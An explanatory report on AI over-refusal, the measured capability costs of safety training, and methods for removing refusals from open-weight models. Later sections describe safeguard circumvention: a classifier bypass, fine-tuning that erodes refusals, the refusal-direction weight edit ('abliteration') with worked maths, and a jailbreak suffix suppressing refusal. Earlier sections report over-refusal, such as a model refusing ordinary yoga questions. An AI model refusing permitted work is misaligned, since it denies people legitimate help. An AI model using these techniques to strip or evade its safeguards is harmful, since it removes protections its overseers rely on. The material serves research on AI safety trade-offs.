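OpenAI responded by no longer treating each request as something to accept or refuse in full. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with a question about setting off fireworks electrically from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. It had learned to judge the user's intent from how the request appeared, and a change of wording can hide that intent.

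For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to judge its own answer instead. The model learned to choose between answering fully, giving safe general guidance, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two reward models scored each reply for helpfulness and safety on scales from 0 to 1, and the training program multiplied the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

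When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, a complete but dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and useful general guidance 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can within the safety limits.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects, taken from real ChatGPT use. The model with the new training was safer on requests whose purpose was unclear and about equally safe on the rest. In blind comparisons of the models' answers on illicit subjects, people found the model with the new training more helpful 53% of the time and the other model more helpful 30% of the time.

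These results show less about over-refusal than they seem to. Helpfulness improved only slightly on harmless prompts, but by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious ones, where the new model offered warnings and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. The method makes refusals more useful, but it can also withhold more information. A professional who asked the fireworks question would have got the numbers from o3, while GPT-5 offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. A test that measures only flat refusals would count that change as an improvement or fail to detect it.

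### Where Fable 5's cyber safeguards draw the line

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it knowingly set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. Blocking them means that fewer dangerous requests get through by mistake, and that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers' boundary is likely to unlock only something harmless. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Anthropic model.

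The model soon had an even stricter filter. On June 12, 2026, three days after its release, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. The company said the bypass had exposed no special danger, since its own tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

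After restoring access, Anthropic published the categories that the classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing or modifying malware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, turning vulnerabilities into working attacks | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
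| Benign | Debugging, patching, reverse engineering malware | Allow, apart from errors |

The defender may therefore ask for help taking malware apart, but not for help modifying it to see whether the company's antivirus software still catches it. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques and says it blocks these techniques because of the harm they can do.

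Making restrictions visible can also increase over-refusal. When Anthropic switched from hidden to visible limits on help with AI development, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, reports that the model blocks far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did and is about as resistant to an automated attacker. Anyone can now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, although it still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they suggest that better classifiers can reduce over-refusal without making misuse easier. Fable 5.1 still blocks more harmless work than Opus 5.

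### Access for vetted users

No classifier can determine from the text alone whether a request to break into a computer system comes from a criminal or from someone the owner has hired. Anthropic says that in its high-risk category, the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Some developers therefore vet users and relax restrictions for those who pass.

Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. Biologists can apply for it through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. At the model's release, Anthropic said that security workers would soon be able to get looser cyber safeguards through a similar programme. Businesses on its Enterprise plan can also use a product that scans their code with Mythos 5.1, without getting direct access to the model.

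Vetting gives recognised professionals much of what they were missing. It probably does less for students, hobbyists and independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them. Governments can also limit who gets access. After the June suspension, the first to regain Mythos 5 were US organisations that the government had approved.

### What a refusal costs

Vetted access is also good evidence that a refusal need not mean lost ability. When a biologist gets an answer from Mythos 5.1 that Fable 5.1's filter would have blocked, the ability was already there. Similarly, Llama 2 answered questions it had previously refused after its system prompt was changed, without being retrained. When a refusal comes from the weights, it is harder to find out what the model can still do.

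For the user, a model that refuses a task is no more useful than one that can't do it. A refusal can be worse than a mediocre answer, which the user could have corrected. Weidener and colleagues point out that in automated research, where a language model runs a chain of specialised programs, a refusal at any step stops the chain. They cite a test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

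The complaint is now weak for everyday requests but strong for people whose work involves dangerous subjects, especially in biology and security. Some of them have good reason to prefer a less capable model that will complete the whole task.

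## Whether safety training makes models less capable

According to the lobotomy claim, safety training damages a model's abilities, even on requests it still answers. Few studies compare two copies of a model that differ only in safety training. Most of the evidence instead compares a base model with the finished product, which has also been trained to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. If the finished product performs worse, the cause may have nothing to do with refusals.

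*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a new method of safety training, defines the loss that matters here:

safety tax = reasoning accuracy before safety training − reasoning accuracy after it

Both measurements must come from the same model. The alignment tax is broader than the safety tax because it also covers other abilities and other kinds of post-training. People often cite evidence of an alignment tax as if it were evidence of a safety tax.

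### Knowledge and exam questions

The best-known alignment tax is InstructGPT's loss on reading-comprehension and translation tests. Nothing in the reward model's score depends on translation, so the weights behind that skill can drift during RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text back in by giving the training program a second goal:

objective = reward + γ × log p(ordinary pretraining text)

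The number γ sets how much the second goal counts. That goal penalizes any change that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding it removed most of the loss, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests. Both versions were trained on the same human preferences, including the preference for harmless answers. Much of the original loss therefore came from how OpenAI trained the model, and could be avoided without changing the preferences it learned.

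A later study, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), found that RLHF similarly lowered scores on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy it tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model. Merging reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

The size of the model also matters. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that modest steps to make a model helpful, honest and harmless did not hurt large models. Anthropic then applied full RLHF to models of several sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The smaller models got worse on a wide range of tests, which the paper calls "severe 'alignment taxes'". The two largest, with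 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, improved on language tests that gave them only the question, and did as well as before when the tests also included a few worked examples.

That last detail suggests that RLHF taught the large models to work out from the question alone what kind of answer the tester wants, which a base model can pick up from worked examples. If so, they had become easier to use without learning anything new. It is less clear why the small models got worse, but they may have had less capacity to learn new behaviour without overwriting something else. Anthropic trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the experiment doesn't isolate safety training either, but it does make the InstructGPT result look less general.

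OpenAI published the most relevant figures for a large commercial model in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the GPT-4 base model and the RLHF-trained version on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%.

Individual exams moved much more than the average:

| Exam (multiple-choice questions) | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
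| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Biology | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

RLHF appears to have made GPT-4 worse at mathematics on the SAT but better on the GRE. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The GRE percentages are consistent with a 40-question test, on which ten points is four questions. The same caution applies to any judgment based on a single task, including Bubeck's unicorn drawings.

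The GPT-4 comparison has two other limits. OpenAI left out free-response questions because base models follow instructions poorly, which would have made the comparison unfair, so the result provides little evidence about long answers. It also measures the net effect of all post-training, so gains from learning to follow instructions could have cancelled out a loss from safety training. But if safety training had badly damaged GPT-4's knowledge, the rest of post-training would have had to offset the loss almost exactly, which seems unlikely.

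### The Safety Tax experiments

The best evidence for the lobotomy claim comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of safety training by training open-weight reasoning models further on only safety examples and testing them before and after.

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to reason at length. That training had made the model much better at hard problems but also much more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues then trained it for five passes over one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with example answers.

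The two datasets use different examples of refusal. In SafeChain, each answer begins with a long chain of thought about what the user wants and what harm might follow. In DirectRefusal, which Huang and colleagues built, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.

The reasoning scores come from AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

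| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but cut average accuracy by 31 points, making the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. Training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Nearly half of that 7-point loss comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems, of which the model solved three fewer. The DirectRefusal loss is far too large and consistent to be chance.

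Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, at least when developers train for one and then the other. Their own results for two other models make this doubtful. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model got no safer, a trade-off with safety can't explain the lower score. On a DeepSeek model of the same size, SafeChain lowered the score by only 1 point, although it also reduced harmful answers less than it had for s1.1-32B.

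It is also unclear how much of the drop in accuracy after DirectRefusal training reflects lost capability. Every example trained the model to stop thinking after one sentence, and none included a harmless question that needed a long answer. A model trained this way may also stop thinking too early on mathematics problems, or refuse them. The accuracy scores count a refusal or a wrong hasty guess the same as a failed attempt. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 similarly scored lower on happy-number questions because it no longer wrote out its work.

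Commercial safety training looks different from what Huang and colleagues tested. They used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples, and they acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Safety examples were only a small part of the Olmo 3 data, and Olmo 3.1 improved at mathematics and safety in the same training run. A company would also notice a 31-point loss on standard benchmarks before release.

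### Whether the safety tax is avoidable

Huang and colleagues guessed that the DeepSeek model lost so little because its safety training used text similar to its own. The SafeChain answers came from a larger DeepSeek reasoning model, which writes much like the smaller one.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this guess on a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts. For each of three published safety sets, they trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on examples the model had rewritten in its own words, keeping the original wherever the rewrite went wrong. The training was otherwise identical.

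| Safety set | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, model's own wording | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, model's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The experiment confirms that safety training can badly damage a reasoning model, since the losses with the original wording were even larger than those in the 32-billion-parameter model. But two copies about equally safe differed by up to 30 points in accuracy depending on how their training examples were worded. Most of the damage from DirectRefusal came from shifting the model towards an unfamiliar way of writing. However, the copies trained on reworded examples still scored 9 to 16 points below the original model.

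Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to teach the model to refuse effectively. They suggest that the model already knew how to recognise harmful requests, and that safety training mainly activates this knowledge. If so, five rounds of training on 1,000 refusals is much more than the model needs, and the excess may cause much of the harm to its capabilities.

Imitation can cause the same kind of loss even when the examples have nothing to do with safety. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares ways of training a model on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on six tests of other subjects by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Reinforcement learning can also cause losses, as it did with InstructGPT, but InstructGPT's reward was based on human preferences rather than correct solutions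 to problems.

Several groups have tried to use these differences. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own refusals for training, and reports that this preserved the model's reasoning. Its average rate of harmful responses was 4.5%, compared with 11.5% for SafePath, an earlier method trained on the same prompts. *SAVeR²* gives the model a short warm-up on safety examples, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. It trains on prompts of moderate difficulty and aims to improve safety without reducing general ability.

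*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data so that the model is better aligned before post-training begins. It reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

There is still some dispute about whether even plain imitation has to make a model worse at reasoning. The SafeChain paper reported that training on its dataset improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this with a subset of the data. Together, the experiments show that safety training can make a model worse at reasoning, and that how much worse depends mostly on how developers train it. They all use fairly small open-weight models, so the size of any such effect in the leading commercial models is unknown.

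### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability should be correct. This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers to check.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. A tester groups a model's answers by the probability the model gave them, finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, the GPT-4 base model scored 0.007, meaning its probabilities were off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, it scored 0.074, or about seven percentage points.

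The loss is easy to understand from the two kinds of training. Suppose that, for some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A. Pretraining penalises the model by

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

on average, which is smallest when p = 0.7. The best the model can do is to report the true odds. Now suppose a reward model gives 1 point for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The average reward is

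0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is largest when p = 1. The model does best by always choosing A, even though A is wrong 30% of the time. In practice, RLHF includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so the probabilities shift only part of the way. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same effect, noting that RLHF skews a model's output towards the more likely answers.

Under this explanation, rewarding a model for good recipes or tidy code would have the same effect as rewarding it for safety. OpenAI's comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so it can't show whether safety training had any additional effect.

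The loss of calibration isn't inevitable, either. *SuperHF* (2023) measured calibration by the squared distance from the line of perfect calibration, so its figures can't be compared with OpenAI's. RLHF reduced the error from 0.0212 to 0.0162 when it started from the base model LLaMA, but raised it to 0.0102 when it started from an instruction-tuned model. An alternative that replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training reduced the error to 0.0050.

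Calibration is probably the clearest measured loss in GPT-4, but few of the people who called the model lobotomized could have noticed it. OpenAI tested the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which ChatGPT users don't see. A chatbot whose probabilities are badly calibrated can still often say that it may be wrong.

### Variety and creativity

The complaint that chatbots' writing has become bland has better support. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) compares base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. The chat versions concentrated more probability on a few likely words, and their answers formed tight clusters and kept returning to the same themes. The subtitle, "The Price of Debiasing Language Models", attributes this to efforts to remove bias and toxicity. But the chat versions also went through other post-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether debiasing was responsible.

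A study that involved no safety training suggests that safety training wasn't the main cause. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise posts from the website Reddit. They first trained it to imitate summaries written by people, then used RLHF with about 64,000 comparisons in which people chose the better summary. None of this training had anything to do with refusing requests.

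Kirk and colleagues then had each version write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, as if the model were using one style for everything. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse".

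RLHF also improved the summaries, including those of news articles, which the model had not seen in training. Kirk and colleagues tried to recover the lost variety by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the model, but this reduced both quality and variety. They saw no meaningful loss of variety in a second set of models, trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, don't work well on long answers.

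West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, looked at tasks in which being predictable is a handicap. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, three of them from stages of Tulu 3, an openly published training recipe. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base model slightly favoured 7 too, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

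The models also played two games against a program that could see the probability of each move. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even against such an opponent. In hide-and-seek, the model picks a hiding place each round and wins if the program looks somewhere else. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter models.

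| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3, imitation only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3, with preference training added | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own post-trained version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Preference training lowered both scores, but in hide-and-seek the imitation step had already caused more than half of the drop. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, made little further difference. West and Potts didn't separate the safety examples from the rest at any stage.

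Other studies also find that imitation has mixed effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that imitation can make a model's output more or less varied, depending on the model and the examples. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures output after each step of post-training and also finds that imitation and reward-based training affect variety differently.

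The loss of randomness can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose between options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of replies named the same one. In some cases, the preferred option was over a million times as likely as the alternative. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes word choices more random, can't overcome a gap that large. The models could still describe the correct odds when asked, so they hadn't lost the knowledge. The paper attributes the failure to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

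Creative writing is harder to score than a game. West and Potts had people compare four-line poems on four everyday subjects, such as coffee and sleep. People judged the base model's poem the most original on all four subjects, but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The study is small, with 15 poems per subject, but it suggests how preference training could make poetry bland by teaching models to write the pleasant poems that raters reward.

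### Raters' taste for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation, which they call typicality bias. They argue that people tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even when the alternative is just as good. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Within these pairs, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability. A base model is trained to predict ordinary text, so its probabilities are a reasonable measure of how typical an answer is.

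A reward model trained on such ratings learns the bias along with everything else:

reward = true quality + α × log p_base(answer)

Here p_base is the base model's probability and α is the strength of the bias, which Zhang and colleagues estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. RLHF raises the reward while a penalty of strength β holds the model near its starting point. If the starting point is the base model, the best possible result is

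p_trained ∝ p_base^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ = 3, the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. Users will see the second and third jokes much less often, even though they are as funny as the first. With no bias, α is 0 and γ is 1, so all three jokes keep their original probabilities.

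More data doesn't solve this, because the bias is in what people prefer, not in random errors that average out. Raters can introduce it when they compare two coffee jokes, just as they can when they compare two refusals.

Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the lost variety is easy to get back. A user can ask for five jokes with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. On creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as they were when models were asked for one at a time, and *Verbalized Sampling* reports that it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for five. The average variety score rose from 30.0 to 58.8 when the models only listed five jokes, and to 62.5 when they added probabilities.

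Asking for several answers with probabilities barely changed how often models refused. On 353 harmful requests, six models refused 98.2% on average when asked directly and 97.5% when asked this way, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence that refusal and lack of variety are largely separate, since variety can change a great deal while refusal rates stay almost the same.

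Variety also isn't valuable in itself, since a model can produce varied nonsense. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counts only differences among usable answers. By that measure, preference-trained models scored higher than base models. Their wording varied less, but many more of their answers were usable, so they produced a wider range of good ones. A writer who wants one strange, brilliant line from a hundred attempts might still choose the base model.

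*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that different companies' models often gave strikingly similar answers to questions with no single right answer. Individual models also repeated themselves. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where the project began, describes a collection of 26,000 real questions and more than 31,000 human judgments. The study doesn't compare models before and after safety training, so it can't identify the cause of the similarity. Similar training text, similar preference data, or companies training on each other's output could produce it. But if blandness came mainly from each company's rules about what to refuse, models with different rules would probably differ more.

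### What removing refusals would leave in place

The evidence mostly points to preference training in general, rather than training to refuse, as the source of bland writing. Preference training made summaries more alike even when safety wasn't a goal, and typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text, can affect ratings on any subject. Removing refusals leaves these other effects of preference training in the weights, so someone who downloads an uncensored model for livelier writing could get one that answers every request but still repeats the same joke about coffee.

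Safety training may add to the blandness. Raters who reward caution could teach a model to weaken its stories with caution, for example by having a villain keep apologising. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect by training two models that differ only in whether they received the safety comparisons, then comparing how varied their writing is.

Developers can restore variety more directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the data used in post-training, describes methods that keep good but unusual answers in the preference data or explicitly reward novelty, neither of which requires a model to refuse less.

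Reasoning is different, because experiments there have isolated the effect of safety training and found damage. But removing refusals may not repair it. If imitation has changed how a model reasons, the change may affect much more of the model than the part that controls refusal.

| Ability | Size of the loss | Best evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | None on average in GPT-4 (73.7% before, 74.0% after) | *GPT-4 Technical Report*; all post-training | No overall loss to explain |
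| Reading comprehension and translation | Lower scores on some tests in InstructGPT, mostly recovered | Ouyang and colleagues; RLHF as a whole | Weights drifting during RLHF |
| Reasoning | 7 to 39 points in small open-weight models; 9 to 16 with reworded examples | Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues; safety training alone | Imitating refusals in an unfamiliar style, with no other tasks mixed in |
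| Calibration | Average error up from 0.007 to 0.074 in GPT-4 | *GPT-4 Technical Report*; all post-training | Rewards that favour the likeliest answer |
| Variety of writing | Large for repeated summaries of one post, small across posts | Kirk and colleagues; RLHF with no safety training | Preference training, including raters' taste for familiar text |
| Unpredictability in games | Hide-and-seek score down from 51 to between 6 and −38 | West and Potts; base model against four post-trained versions | Both imitation and preference training |
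| Originality of poems | Base model won on all four subjects | West and Potts; base model against two post-trained versions | Raters preferring pleasant poems |

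## How refusals are removed from downloadable models

People make an uncensored model either by training an open-weight model further or by editing its weights directly. They can also avoid refusals without changing a model, by jailbreaking it or using a base model.

| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Only the prompt | One conversation, or until the provider blocks it | Wording that works, but no access to the weights |
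| Base model | Nothing | As long as anyone has the file | A developer that publishes its base model |
| Fine-tuning without refusals | The weights, through further training | In every copy of the new file | The weights, many example conversations and computing power for training |
| Direct edit | The weights, through a calculation | In every copy of the new file | The weights and some sample requests, but no example answers |

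For most closed chatbots, a jailbreak is the only option.

### Base models also refuse

Base models can refuse harmful requests even though nobody has trained them to. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to chat models built from them. The chat models refused 90% of the requests on average, and the base models refused 48%.

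When a base model is given what looks like a conversation with an assistant, and the user has just asked for something harmful, a refusal is a likely continuation. Newer base models may also have learned from ChatGPT's refusals, which people have copied all over the web. But those refusals can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it often claimed not to understand or not to know how. Refusal rates also vary a lot between models. Pythia, an older base model, refused only 13% in a later check.

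A base model is therefore a poor substitute for an uncensored chatbot. It can still refuse, and it doesn't reliably follow instructions.

### Fine-tuning

The early uncensored models were made by fine-tuning. In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford published several that became well known. Developers of open chat models often trained them on conversations with ChatGPT, including ones in which it refused requests. Hartford removed those conversations and trained on the rest, so his models learned to behave like assistants from examples without refusals.

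This method requires no harmful examples. The remaining answers probably contribute as much to the effect as the removal of refusals does. The base model may already have some tendency to refuse, and training it on thousands of conversations in which the assistant always answers makes refusals less likely.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a finished chat model's refusals, even if nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5.

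| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

(The starting rates for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

Harmless training weakened the safeguards but did not remove them. It also affected GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune as a private copy without seeing its weights. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students. The company might assume that the original safeguards still work and not retest them.

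Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 gave no harmful answers in testing. After fine-tuning on only 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, they gave harmful answers to 59.6% and 85.7% of the test requests. Other abilities the models had acquired through fine-tuning, including answering science questions, declined much less. So refusal seems unusually fragile, and general forgetting doesn't fully explain its loss.

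*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations from researchers. Safety training may mainly change the first few words of a reply, so a model that learns to begin with an answer continues with it. Its effect may also depend on a small share of the weights. Because pretraining involves far more data, a model may drift back towards what it learned there. Some harmless datasets also do more damage than others. These explanations are compatible with each other and with the finding by Xie and colleagues that ten examples were enough to teach a model to refuse, since a behaviour learned from so little training may also be easy to remove.

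### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove refusals without further training. The team studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

A model's activation for each token is a long list of numbers, and each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the list. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and a list of several thousand has a direction in the same sense. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions, so that an activation extends further in a concept's direction when that concept is present.

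To look for a direction connected with refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless requests and compared the averages:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Each request has its own subject and wording, but averaging across many requests largely cancels out those differences and leaves what distinguishes one group from the other. The calculation produces a candidate for each place in the model where the researchers measured activations, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

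A difference in averages shows only that the model's activations vary with the harmfulness of the request. To test whether this difference affects the model's behaviour, Arditi and colleagues added the direction to the activations on harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B normally lists the health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction added it replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

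They then did the opposite and removed the direction while the models read harmful requests. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1, and x an activation. The new activation is

x' = x − (r·x)r

The dot product r·x measures how far x points along r. Multiplying it by r gives the part of x that lies in that direction, and the formula subtracts that part.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5). Then

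r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7

(r·x)r = 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)

x' = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0. Anything the model represented at right angles to r is unchanged.

The two-number example makes the operation look more destructive than it is. Removing one direction there takes away one of only two dimensions and shrinks x from a length of about 7 to 1. In one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, each activation has 5,120 numbers, so removing one direction leaves 5,119 dimensions. This helps explain how a model could stop refusing and keep nearly all of its other abilities, though testing is needed to find out whether it does.

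All 13 models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests after Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. To measure this, the researchers searched the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and had a separate safety model judge whether the content was harmful. The second check matters because a model can stop apologising and still give a useless answer.

Changing activations in this way requires software that intervenes every time the model runs. But Arditi and colleagues showed that changing the weights once has exactly the same effect. Subtracting the part of a layer's weights that produces output along r prevents the layer from adding anything to the activation in that direction, whatever the prompt. The result is an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and run.

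The edit doesn't always override the system prompt. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with Meta's default one, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, gave harmful answers to 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. Further tests suggested that the wording of Meta's prompt was not the only reason for the gap, and that the two model families may respond differently to system prompts. The system prompt is a weak safeguard on a private machine, since the user controls it.

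### From interpretability to abliteration

The discovery came from interpretability research, which tries to explain how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. Other researchers had already found directions for truth, sentiment and humour. Refusal was a good next subject because nearly every chat model refuses some requests, and refusals are fairly easy to recognise. Arditi and colleagues added and removed the direction to test whether it caused refusal or merely accompanied it.

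Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study jailbreaks that add a string of apparent nonsense to the end of a harmful request. It had been unclear why these work. In a small Qwen model, one such string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. Parts of the model that normally respond to the harmful request and push the activation towards refusal were responding to the nonsense instead. The jailbreak suppressed, for a single reply, the same internal signal that the weight edit suppresses permanently. The experiment covered only one model and one string, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

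The researchers knew they were also publishing a way to remove safeguards. They estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5 in computing, and acknowledged that their method was simpler than fine-tuning. They argued that publication would make removing refusals only slightly easier, since people could already do it by fine-tuning, and that it was important to show how brittle the safeguards were.

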